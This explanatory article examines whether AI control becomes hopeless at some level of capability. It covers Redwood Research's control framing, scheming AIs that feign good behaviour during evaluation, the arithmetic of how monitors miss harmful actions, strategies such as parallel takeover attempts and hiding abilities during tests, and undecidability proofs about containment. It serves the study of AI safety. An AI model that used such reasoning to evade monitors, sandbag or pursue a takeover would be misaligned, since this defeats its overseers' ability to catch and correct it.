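# Galaxy-brained superintelligence: is there a level of capability at which AI control becomes hopeless?

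## What does "galaxy-brained superintelligence" mean?

A galaxy-brained superintelligence is a hypothetical AI so capable that outside safeguards could not keep it in check. Researchers use the term for a level of capability at which it is "basically hopeless to control the AIs". They work in AI safety, which studies how to prevent severe harm from AI systems, and mostly in a branch called AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work out of an AI that may be working against its developers. Control researchers generally concede that their methods will eventually stop working as AIs improve. The case for investing in control depends heavily on two open questions: how capable an AI would have to be for that to happen, and how much good people could do with weaker AIs before then.

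The name is informal, and people who use it admit that it is a bit silly. In internet slang, "galaxy-brained" is a mocking word for reasoning so elaborate that it has lost touch with common sense. Here it refers, without the mockery, to how intelligent the AI is. Even a system running in one data centre would qualify if nobody could control it.

### Control and alignment

Suppose a developer trains an AI, tests it, and finds it helpful and honest. The AI may have the goals the developer hoped for, or it may have quite different goals and behave well because it understands that bad behaviour in a test would lead the developer to retrain it or shut it down. In a 2024 dialogue, *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt call the second possibility scheming, meaning that the AI performs well in training and evaluations in order to gain power later.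 ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.)

Developers can respond to the danger of scheming with alignment or control. Alignment means giving an AI goals such that it does not want to cause disaster. Control means putting safeguards around the AI that prevent disaster even if alignment has failed and the AI is trying to subvert them. The host of AXRP's episode *27* (2024), a podcast interview with Greenblatt and another control researcher, Buck Shlegeris, described aligned AIs as ones that don't want to take over the world and controlled AIs as ones that couldn't do it even if they tried.

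Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who both work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the general case for control in a 2024 essay, *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. They present alignment and control as two lines of defence, so that a scheming AI can cause a catastrophe only if both fail. They compare this to corporate security. A company that takes security seriously can't be sure that no employee has been bribed or planted, so it makes sure that a few disloyal employees couldn't do much damage.

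The essay also defines control more exactly. A set of safeguards has "the control property" with respect to an AI if any plan of subversion the AI could find and carry out would have at most a small probability of an unacceptable outcome, such as the AI copying itself out of the developer's servers or hacking the developer's data centre. Control in this sense is a matter of degree, since someone has to decide how small the probability must be. It also depends on both the AI and the safeguards, so an AI that is under control at one company might not be at another with weaker safeguards. An AI can misbehave and still be under control. If the developer catches it before any catastrophe, Redwood Research counts that as a success, partly because catching an AI in the act would make the case for stopping much more persuasive.

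Greenblatt explains in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* that Redwood chose the word "control" because it suggests a need for continued vigilance. People could relax around an AI that was truly aligned, but a controlled AI is safe only while the safeguards hold.

Control is appealing largely because developers can assess it from what an AI can do. They don't have to work out what it wants, which is much harder when the AI has a motive to hide it. But this also limits control, because safety that relies on an AI being unable to do something lasts only until the AI becomes able to do it. Alignment has no such obvious limit, although it may be difficult to achieve for other reasons.

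### Why control research began with early AIs

Until a few years ago, control attracted little interest. Shlegeris said in a 2025 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the simplest reason was that AI felt further away. People thought about it from a big-picture perspective and naturally focused on "really superhuman superintelligence". External safeguards do look unlikely to work against such a system. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had the impression that many people thought control was somewhat hopeless and concluded that the only option was to make AIs friendly.

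Redwood's answer was to pick a nearer target, and the argument for doing so runs through three properties that an AI might have:

- It is *very dangerous* if it could cause an existential catastrophe in the absence of countermeasures.
- It is *transformatively useful* if, fully deployed, it could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs. Redwood Research expects that it would do this mainly by speeding up research and development, perhaps thirtyfold.
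- It is *uncontrollable* if it is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging the tests of those safeguards, that controlling it is infeasible.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt's central prediction is that, as developers build increasingly capable AIs, they will reach systems that are both very dangerous and transformatively useful before they reach systems that are uncontrollable. AIs should become dangerous and useful at roughly the same time because both depend on the same skills: broad knowledge, complicated planning, programming, communication, and an understanding of one's own situation. That part of the argument seems fairly secure. The claim that AIs will become transformatively useful before they become uncontrollable seems less secure, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt find their optimism about it harder to justify briefly. It rests partly on the expectation that an AI can speed up safety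 research without being vastly better than teams of human experts at especially hazardous things such as hacking and persuasion, and partly on their having thought through many particular cases.

If the prediction is right, there will be a period in which AIs are worth using, too dangerous to use carelessly, and still possible to control. Control is a plan for that period. Redwood Research says the approach won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs. Once the capability gap between an AI and the people and weaker AIs overseeing it grows too wide, developers will need something else, most obviously alignment. Redwood Research's *Reading List*, last updated in July 2025, includes an essay by Greenblatt called *Jankily Controlling Superintelligence* ("jankily" means in a makeshift, unreliable way), but it appears among contingency plans and speculative bets, separate from the main plan.

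Critics of control agree about this boundary but draw a different lesson from it. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth argues that early transformatively useful AIs were never the main threat. He expects most of the danger to come from the stronger AIs that follow, which control does not claim to handle.

"Galaxy-brained" means nearly the same as "uncontrollable" in Redwood's sense, but Redwood's longer definition makes two things clearer. First, control has to leave the AI useful, since anyone can make an AI harmless by never running it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect that for sufficiently powerful AIs, it will become impossible to find control methods that are not "unaffordably inefficient", meaning methods that still leave the developer with enough useful work to justify the trouble. Second, control can break down because people don't know what the AI can do.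 Some people who use the term define it as an AI so intelligent that nobody can be confident about what it could accomplish, even with few resources and many constraints. This is a claim about human knowledge, and it could come true before control becomes hopeless. An AI's safeguards might be good enough without anyone being able to know it, though the distinction may make little practical difference to a developer who must decide whether to switch the AI on.

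### How the term differs from "superintelligence"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best individual humans "in virtually all domains of interest". An AI could meet this standard and still be less capable than a large number of people working together with good tools and plenty of time. Bostrom uses the term "strong superintelligence" for a level of intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal".

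A galaxy-brained AI is closer to a strong superintelligence than to the basic kind, but Bostrom's terms compare an intellect with other intellects, whereas "galaxy-brained" compares it with the safeguards around it. Humanity never applies its combined intellect to a single problem. If the people guarding an AI could use only a small fraction of that intellect, control might become hopeless at a level well below strong superintelligence.

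A separate term is useful partly because people now use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Some reserve it for AIs that would outclass all of humanity, while others apply it to systems that beat most people at some tasks and fail at others. A claim about what "superintelligence" would do can therefore be plausible under one definition and plainly false under the other. Disputes about the vocabulary have produced several rival terms, including "overwhelming superintelligence" and "takeover-capable AI". Some of the disagreement is only about words, but three of the resulting distinctions matter for AI control.

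**An AI can threaten takeover without being superintelligent.** In this literature, a takeover means that an AI or a group of AIs gains power that humans cannot take back. Individual people have seized control of large parts of the world more than once, although they were cleverer than those around them only in limited ways, if at all. AIs would have advantages that no conqueror had, because a developer can run many copies of one system at once. Redwood Research therefore expects AIs to be very powerful in aggregate, and treats the first transformatively useful ones as probably dangerous already. Waiting for superintelligence before taking precautions would be a mistake.

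**Whether an AI is "overwhelming" depends partly on how well humanity has prepared, while "galaxy-brained" describes the AI itself.** The same system might overwhelm a world with weak computer security and no emergency plan, but fail in one with strong security, a plan and trustworthy AIs on guard. Humanity could therefore avoid facing an overwhelming AI either by not building AIs above a certain level of capability or by making civilisation sturdier. The term "galaxy-brained" is for an AI so capable that sturdier defences would no longer help much.

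This contrast is imperfect, because whether control is hopeless depends partly on the people attempting it and the tools they have. The definition describes the AI alone only if some level of capability defeats every set of safeguards anyone could realistically build. Otherwise, "galaxy-brained" is relative too, and an AI that qualifies in one decade might not in the next. It also matters what counts as one AI. A company might run thousands of copies of a system, none of them a threat alone. If the copies can coordinate, the safeguards have to withstand their combined capability.

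**An AI that nobody can control is different from an AI that could build one.** Some control researchers think it very likely that superintelligent AIs below the galaxy-brained level could produce galaxy-brained successors within months to years if they were given the necessary resources or stole them. It is much less clear that they could do so with very few resources. This distinction matters most in practice because the two kinds of AI call for different handling. If an AI is itself beyond control, the main decision is whether to create it at all, or whether to create it before there is good reason to trust its goals. A controllable AI that could build such a successor may still be worth using, but its developers would need to stop it from building successors they have not approved, by monitoring its work and keeping it away from large amounts of unsupervised computing power.

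How much this distinction helps depends on how much an AI needs in order to improve itself or design something better. People who believe that a mildly superhuman AI could do this with modest resources see little point in separating the two cases, since one would soon turn into the other. Those who think it takes large data centres and many months find the distinction more useful, because the data centres can be guarded during that time. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about control seems to come from this question of resources. Shlegeris, replying to *The Case Against AI Control Research*, raises the possibility of a less direct route, in which escaped scheming AIs might force developers to build uncontrollable superintelligences that they would not otherwise have built.

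### What is true by definition and what is in dispute

Since the term means an AI that safeguards cannot control, the statement "control fails for galaxy-brained superintelligences" is true by definition. We can't infer anything from it about any actual AI, present or future. A person could accept it and still believe that no such AI is possible, or that one is possible but too remote to matter for any decision people now face.

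The substantive claims are about the threshold, the level of capability beyond which control fails for a given set of safeguards and a given state of the world. Researchers can disagree about whether some level of capability would defeat any feasible safeguards. Those who think so can disagree about where that level lies, and in particular whether AIs will become useful enough to help with the problem before they reach it. Researchers can also disagree about whether the threshold is fixed. Better safeguards, and stronger AIs that developers can trust to help with oversight, might raise it. But if AIs improve faster than the threshold rises, these measures would only delay the failure of control.

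There is no agreed scale for the threshold, and discussions tend to use rough levels with uncertain borders. Shlegeris, for instance, thinks control techniques probably reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, and adds "whatever that means".

| Level | Rough meaning | What researchers claim about control |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level | Comparable to skilled people across most cognitive work | Redwood Research: careful developers can probably achieve it for the first transformatively useful AIs, without fundamental breakthroughs |
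| Moderately superintelligent | Better than the best humans at nearly everything, though not beyond all oversight | Shlegeris, replying to *The Case Against AI Control Research*: control techniques probably still reduce risk. A more cautious view among control researchers is that control is likely to be breaking down once AIs are even slightly smarter than any human, unless it proves easy or developers do it very well |
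| Galaxy-brained | So capable that safeguards are basically hopeless | Control fails by definition; whether any AI could reach this level, and where it begins, is in dispute |

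## Why might an AI become too capable to control?

The main reason to expect control to fail at some level of capability is that a very capable AI might have plans its overseers would not understand. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, calls these plans superhuman strategies and treats them as the central difficulty. His *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) defines them as ways of gaining power that people could not have thought of, or could not recognise as harmful while the AI carried them out.

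The possibility of such plans does not by itself show that control must fail. The full argument needs five premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI will have superhuman strategies available to it, including some that people could neither think of nor recognise.
2. People cannot reliably block a plan in advance if they cannot think of it, and they cannot stop it midway if they do not recognise it.
3. No other overseer will be both capable enough to recognise these plans and safe to rely on.
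4. At least one of the plans left open would succeed against the safeguards in place.
5. AIs will become that capable.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, an AI at some level of capability would defeat the safeguards. Premise 5 adds that AIs will reach that level. A separate field of research studies whether weaker AIs could serve as the missing overseer. The claim that one of the AI's plans would succeed is easy to overlook because it can seem to follow from the claim that people could not foresee them all.

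### Plans that people could not think of or recognise

Safeguards can block a harmful plan before an AI tries it, or overseers can notice the plan under way and step in. Carlsmith compares the safeguards to a prison's bars and the overseers to its guards. Safeguards are harder to design against a plan that people could not have thought of, and overseers are less able to stop one that people could not detect.

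Noticing a plan is generally easier than foreseeing it. Prison guards have to recognise only the escape that is happening, whereas the prison's designers have to anticipate every escape the building allows. An AI could therefore be far more inventive than its overseers and still be under control, provided they could recognise its harmful plans when they saw them. Carlsmith accepts this, and the problem as he frames it would go away if people could detect every harmful plan.

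In mathematics, verifying a proof can take much less ability than inventing it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, lists a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture among recent achievements of AI systems. The conjecture concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers. The proof is in a form that a computer program can check step by step, so people can verify it without being able to invent it. No equivalent program exists for plans in the real world, where the harm in an action often depends on its consequences.

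Blocking plans in advance can fail even against an opponent of ordinary ability. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other trying to protect it. The defender could think of any particular theft but cannot block them all, because there are too many and most look innocent until it is too late. This suggests that prevention may be inadequate even against AIs no cleverer than their overseers, in which case control would depend mostly on detection.

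Detection could also fail before an AI is superhuman overall. AIs tend to have uneven abilities, and one that is unremarkable in most respects might be far enough ahead in a single field to produce plans there that nobody would recognise. Carlsmith raises this as a difficulty for his own preferred approach of using control mainly on AIs of roughly human level.

Carlsmith finds it "extremely plausible" that some of a superintelligence's plans would get past both the designers and the guards, though this is a judgement, not a demonstration. Many safety researchers have shared this view, and he describes it as the central reason for their traditional scepticism about "boxing", which means keeping an AI sealed off from the world. He quotes Bostrom on a boxed superintelligence: "sooner or later, it will out." Developers also can't escape the problem by limiting all of the AI's abilities, since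 an AI that is not vastly better than people at cognitive tasks is not a full superintelligence in Carlsmith's sense.

Carlsmith adds four problems that make control harder. Oversight may be too scarce, because checking takes time, money and computing power, and an AI may do far more than overseers can review. It may also be too slow, so that overseers recognise the harm only after it has happened. Either problem could make oversight fail even when overseers are able to recognise a harmful action. The AI may also work against the safeguards, for instance by hiding its abilities during tests, and so may any AIs that help with oversight. Finally, developers have only a limited understanding of how their systems reason, and superhuman reasoning might be hard to follow even with much better tools.

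### The arithmetic of checking

A short calculation helps to separate the problem of scarce oversight from the problem of unrecognisable plans. Suppose an AI needs *k* harmful actions to cause a catastrophe. Overseers check a random share *s* of everything it does, each check recognises a harmful action with probability *d*, and a single recognition is enough to stop the AI. Each harmful action then gets through with probability 1 − sd. If the checks are independent of one another, the probability that all of them get through is

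(1 − sd)^k

Carlsmith works through a case in which the AI must take five harmful actions and overseers check one action in a thousand. He assumes that a check always recognises harm, so *d* is 1 and the AI has a 99.5% chance of avoiding detection. The formula includes *d* only to illustrate how capability might affect that chance, and the values below do not come from measurements of any real AI.

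| Share of actions checked (s) | Chance that a check recognises harm (d) | Harmful actions needed (k) | Chance that all get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 5 | 59% |
| 100% | 90% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 100% | 50% | 5 | 3% |
| 100% | 10% | 5 | 59% |
| 100% | 1% | 5 | 95% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.004% |

The AI's chance of escaping detection depends only on the product of *s* and *d*. It is 59% whether overseers check a tenth of all actions perfectly or check every action with a one-in-ten chance of recognising harm. A developer can raise *s* by spending more, until overseers check everything. But more spending on the same checks doesn't raise *d*, and if *d* has fallen to 1%, the AI still has a 95% chance of escaping detection when every action is checked. Carlsmith therefore regards scarcity and slowness as less fundamental than the other problems, since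 enough computing power could make oversight both fast and comprehensive if people can trust the automated overseers.

Capability affects control mainly through *d*. An AI working against its overseers won't choose its plan at random, so the relevant *d* is the value for the plan it chooses, which may be much lower than the average over all harmful plans. A more capable AI has more plans to choose from, so if the overseers stay the same, its hardest plan to recognise can only become harder.

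An AI is also easier to catch when its plan requires more harmful actions. An overseer who recognises one harmful action in a hundred will very likely miss a plan of five, but will almost certainly catch a plan of a thousand. Safeguards that force an AI to take more harmful actions before it can cause a catastrophe are therefore valuable even when detection is poor. This advantage would shrink if more capable AIs could get the same result with fewer harmful actions.

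Assuming independence overstates the overseers' chance of catching the AI. Someone who misses the first step of a plan because they don't understand it will probably miss the rest for the same reason. In the extreme case, where one misunderstanding hides all five actions, the AI has a 50% chance of going undetected instead of 3% when overseers check every action with *d* at 50%.

The calculation also assumes that overseers recognize the harm in time. If an AI needs a thousand harmful actions and overseers check one in a thousand, they have about a 63% chance of checking at least one. But that doesn't help if nobody reads the warning until the next morning and the harm is done by then. Even a prompt warning is useful only if overseers can respond safely. A developer can usually pause the AI, but Carlsmith points out that pausing might be dangerous if the AI is in the middle of fighting a war.

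Overseers can, however, check some actions more closely than others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends limiting what an AI can do without further authorisation and focusing on the decisions with the greatest potential impact. Overseers could then check every important action while checking very few actions overall. This seems clearly better than random sampling, but it relies on overseers knowing which actions are important, and a superhuman strategy might consist entirely of actions that look trivial.

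### Overseers who think too slowly

Carlsmith treats slowness as a practical problem that computing power could do a lot to solve, but Anthony Aguirre considers it one of the main reasons that people could not control a superintelligence. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025), a paper from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, asks the reader to imagine a chief executive who experiences time 50 times more slowly than the company does. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks.

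In *Import AI 435*, a newsletter about AI research, Jack Clark (2025), who works at the AI company Anthropic, describes how the staff mean no harm but can't wait weeks for each decision, so they find ways to bypass their boss. Eventually the company runs itself. Clark finds the analogy quite persuasive.

The story adds to the argument from superhuman strategies because nobody in it is scheming. Aguirre thinks that even if a superintelligence were perfectly aligned, the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make human control over it impossible or meaningless. Aguirre also argues that control sets people against something faster and more strategic than they are, which is a losing position whatever constraints the AI starts under. A further argument is that companies and countries in a race have strong incentives to delegate more to AI and to neglect careful control.

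Aguirre's definition of control is more demanding than Redwood Research's. His "meaningful human control" requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Redwood requires only that the AI be very unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome. An AI whose reasoning nobody could follow would fail Aguirre's test, but it might pass Redwood's if it had too few opportunities to do serious damage. So even if Aguirre is right that meaningful control can't be achieved, safeguards might still prevent a disaster.

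The executive's difficulty comes from trying to direct the company at the company's own pace. Someone who only wanted to prevent disaster could make the company wait. A developer can pause an AI between tasks or run it no faster than its overseers can follow, which has no real equivalent in an ordinary business. This would sacrifice a lot of useful work, perhaps enough to make control impractical, and less careful competitors might not do the same.

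Overseers can also decide on a response beforehand. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper about accountability in AI development, gives the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading at a preset level when prices move faster than people can think. Such automatic limits could do much to make up for slow overseers. Superhuman strategies are then a greater difficulty than speed, because somebody has to choose what to measure, and a plan that nobody foresaw might never reach the limit.

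Aguirre thinks it might in theory be possible to control a superintelligence by using formally verified systems, whose properties are mathematically proven, if developers built them with extreme care and expanded their abilities gradually. He thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities and practices.

### Would AI stop improving near the human level?

These concerns depend largely on AI surpassing the best human experts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, argues that it will. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) starts with the history of automation. Once people have automated a mental task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than people can. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals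 to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of human games or strategy, surpassed every human player in three days.

The essay then compares computers with brains. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and computers can have far more working memory and storage. Developers can redesign and update an AI quickly, and AIs may come to do this work themselves, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Human brains evolved under limits that had nothing to do with intelligence. For example, a larger brain needs a wider birth canal, and too wide a birth canal would have made it hard to walk upright. By contrast, developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

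The comparison with brains seems a strong reason to doubt that progress would stop at the human level in particular. Go is weaker evidence about how quickly AIs would surpass humans in other fields. The game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself as much as its developers like. AIs can't practise persuasion, politics or laboratory science in that way.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies the computation available to AI by about 1.5 a year, growing investment by 2.5, and more efficient algorithms by 3. Together these multiply it by about 11, which they round down to 10. If that continued for a decade, the total would grow ten-billionfold. The effect on capability is much less certain. Progress could be slow if each new ability requires exponentially more computing power, and they think current methods may reach their limits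 by the end of the 2020s. But they conclude that nobody can rule out that progress will continue to accelerate. They also stress that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

The argument that AI control becomes hopeless holds only if AIs surpass humans by so much that their overseers cannot recognise what they are doing. MIRI thinks the gap would be enormous. As a minimum, it suggests picturing a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal human speed, each doing about two hundred years of thinking every week.

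MIRI concedes that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster as a result, because experiments take time. A car that goes a hundred times faster would not let anyone shop a hundred times faster. MIRI replies that fast thinkers would find ways around the delays, as designers of space probes use careful planning and cheap simulations to avoid slow, expensive tests. They surely would to some extent, but it is hard to know how far thought can replace experiment.

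### Does it follow that control fails?

Even if AIs become this capable and have plans that nobody could foresee or recognise, one of those plans would still have to work for the AIs to escape control. A safeguard can stop a plan that nobody imagined, just as a thick wall stops every escape that has to go through it, including those the architect never considered. An AI might have thousands of ingenious plans that all depend on something the safeguards deny it.

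Carlsmith says that people, on their own, can't *ensure* in advance that an AI has no harmful options. This is a claim about what people can know, and it does not show that the AI would succeed. That conclusion needs a further premise, for example that every real system has some flaw that a clever enough adversary could exploit.

MIRI draws an analogy with chess, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people. MIRI adds that real life would be harder for us than chess because it offers many more options. But chess players start with equal armies, whereas an AI under control starts with very little, in a position its overseers chose. A strong enough player can overcome some disadvantages but not others. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*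 (2026) similarly argues that even a successful manipulator may have to get past institutional and technical checkpoints.

MIRI also argues that a superintelligence could attempt many takeovers at once, and "only one of them needs to work". Whether this helps the AI depends on what happens when overseers catch one attempt. With full checking, *d* at 50% and five harmful actions per attempt, a single attempt has a 3% chance of going unnoticed. If catching one attempt doesn't stop the others, ten independent attempts have about a 27% chance of at least one getting through. If catching any of them leads the developer to shut down every copy of the AI, all fifty harmful actions have to go unnoticed, which has a chance of less than one in a trillion. MIRI's argument is therefore much stronger for AIs that have already escaped than for AIs that a developer can still turn off.

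Carlsmith doubts that people could robustly close off a superintelligence's harmful options without help from trusted AIs that are better than human, and he advises being very sceptical of any safety plan that requires it. He also notes that partial success can be worthwhile, since an AI has less reason to attempt a takeover that will probably fail.

The argument also gives little indication of how suddenly control would fail. *d* could drop sharply if an AI found a kind of plan that its overseers couldn't detect at all, or it could decline gradually as AIs improve. With full checking and five harmful actions, the AI's chance of getting through is 1% when *d* is about 60%, and 50% when *d* is about 13%. If the AI needs fifty harmful actions, *d* has to fall to about 9% before the chance reaches 1%, and to about 1.4% before it reaches 50%. If *d* declines gradually, then, the threshold would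 be a range rather than a single point. A developer who could see *d* falling slowly would have time to strengthen the safeguards or stop, but might not discover a sudden drop until it had led to a catastrophe.

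## Has anyone proved that superintelligence cannot be controlled?

Nobody has proved that people could not control a superintelligence. Researchers have proved the narrower claim that no single procedure can judge correctly, for every possible computer program, whether running it would cause harm. The best-known version of this proof is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016). A revised version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), appeared in a journal and received a lot of press attention. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond the theorem.

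### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, while others run forever, such as one that counts upwards with no instruction to stop. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no such procedure exists.

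The proof starts by assuming that someone has found a procedure that correctly predicts, for every program, whether it will finish. A programmer could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, loops forever if the prediction is that it will finish, and stops if the prediction is that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so the procedure can't be right about every program. Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable. People can still work out whether many individual programs finish, but no single method works for all of them.

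### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to show that a perfect harm-checker is impossible too. The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists. Given any program and any input, it always says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T whose halting is in question.
3. Write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and then does something that definitely harms people.
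4. The new program causes harm if T finishes. If T runs forever, the new program never gets to the harmful part.
5. The harm-checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes. Since T could be any program, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This proof is valid, and it is a special case of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which covers every property of what programs do except those that all programs have or none have.

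The paper's argument about superintelligence requires two more steps. First, it assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input. Second, it defines a machine as "containable" only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise", so a strategy that sometimes blocked a harmless action would not count. This is much more demanding than control in Redwood Research's sense, which permits any number of false alarms as long as the AI remains useful enough to be worth running.

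### What the theorem leaves open

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made the most direct reply. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that developers only need to judge the program they have built, not every possible program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem, and engineers have proved that a particular operating system was correctly implemented. CSER adds that developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that it is unclear why a superintelligence would want to run them. CSER accepts that complex AIs may still be very hard to predict in practice.

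A checker can also err on the side of caution by approving only the programs it can prove safe, so that it never approves a harmful one. The theorem implies that such a checker must reject some safe programs, but it doesn't establish how many or whether they would be useful. A developer could rewrite a rejected program in a form that is easier to check.

Another option is to restrict the kind of program. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note that an ordinary neural network always finishes, because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each output. An AI agent that runs the network repeatedly might not finish, but its developer can limit the number of steps. If a system always finishes and its inputs have a fixed size, its safety is decidable in principle, because someone could test every input. With 300-bit inputs, however,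 there would be more cases to test than atoms in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each output with a "judge" program. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default instead. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge. They repeated the argument in a journal article, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). The title is somewhat overstated, since they acknowledge that a decidable problem may still be intractable and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

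Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs, but argue that a machine limited in this way could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. Their theorem does not support this claim about what useful AI requires. Developers already stop language models after a fixed number of steps, and it isn't obvious that a very capable system would need to run without a limit.

The theorem also assumes machines with unlimited memory, which real computers do not have. A machine with finite memory either stops or eventually repeats an earlier state, so it is possible in principle to determine whether it will stop. This has little practical value, because a machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states. Melo and colleagues suggest that 2^80 states would be more manageable.

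The theorem also permits checkers that are probably right. Alfonseca and colleagues concede in the 2021 version that approximate methods could leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate. That is a large concession, but a low average error rate is less reassuring against a scheming AI, because it would not choose its programs at random.

Finally, a program can do only what its surroundings allow. The program in the proof causes harm because it was written to carry out a harmful operation. If the computer couldn't perform that operation, or a guard blocked it, we could prevent the harm without knowing whether T finishes. In the real world, harmful operations aren't labeled, but that is the problem of superhuman strategies again, and computability theory adds nothing to it.

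### Why the theorem gives no threshold

The ability to run any program is not a sign of great intelligence. Ordinary programming languages have it, and Turing observed that a disciplined person with paper, a pencil and an eraser has it too. Even very simple machines can be hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues mention one with only six internal states that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops.

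The theorem therefore applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. If undecidability made control hopeless, it would already be hopeless for software that people use safely every day. The theorem can't show that control works below some level of capability and fails above it, because capability doesn't appear in the proof.

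Several papers from 2026 try to extend the result. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that a developer may be able to check one fixed, finite system, but no procedure can check a safety property across all finite systems. He also argues that no procedure can determine in advance whether a safe system will remain safe after it rewrites itself.

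The claim about rewriting is too broad as he states it. Under a rule that turned every program into an unsafe one, for example, the answer would always be no. But the claim does hold for some rules of self-modification, and it shows a real weakness in any certificate that a developer issues only once. Gumbau Mezquita also says a developer can avoid the problem by allowing only a small, fixed set of changes, or by pausing the system after each change and checking it again. These methods sacrifice some capability or time, which a developer who wanted control would expect. He accepts that it is an empirical question whether any actual system ever becomes unsafe without its checkers noticing.

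Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, derives a threshold of complexity rather than capability. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a million random digits are far more complex than a million zeros. Hasan proves that every sound proof system has a complexity threshold such that the system can't prove, for any particular case, *both* that the case complies with a safety policy and that its complexity exceeds the threshold. He concludes that no verifier can certify all the compliant cases above the threshold.

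This doesn't follow, because the obstacle is to proving that something is complex, and proving that it complies may still be easy. A number made of a million random digits is extremely complex, but anyone can prove whether it is even by looking at the last digit. Such a number also has no abilities, so complexity is a poor guide to capability.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews other recent limits, including results on how hard it is to verify an AI's alignment over all possible inputs and to filter out harmful prompts. Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in general, but says the verification results are about the worst case and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

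### Yampolskiy's case against control

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that advanced AI can never be fully controllable, drawing on about a dozen fields. He concentrates on what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, can be completely safe.

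Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

| Kind of control | What the car does | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway | People may give dangerous or contradictory orders |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder | Trades some control for some safety and guarantees neither |
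| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop | Also a compromise that guarantees neither |
| Delegated | Takes the passenger to the gym without being asked, because exercise would do them good | The AI is in charge |

Yampolskiy's proof against explicit control is a paradox. Suppose someone orders an AI to disobey. If it obeys the order, it is disobeying, and if it disobeys, it is also failing to do as it was told. So no AI can obey every possible order. This is correct, but it applies equally to a soldier or a simple voice assistant, and it has no bearing on whether an AI is dangerous. A harmless AI would fail his test if it replied that the order made no sense.

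He also offers a proof that no person can predict every decision of a superintelligence, because anyone who could would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this rules out complete prediction, and safeguards require much less than that. Most people can't work out in their heads which digits a calculator will show after a long multiplication, but they can be sure it won't show more digits than fit on the display.

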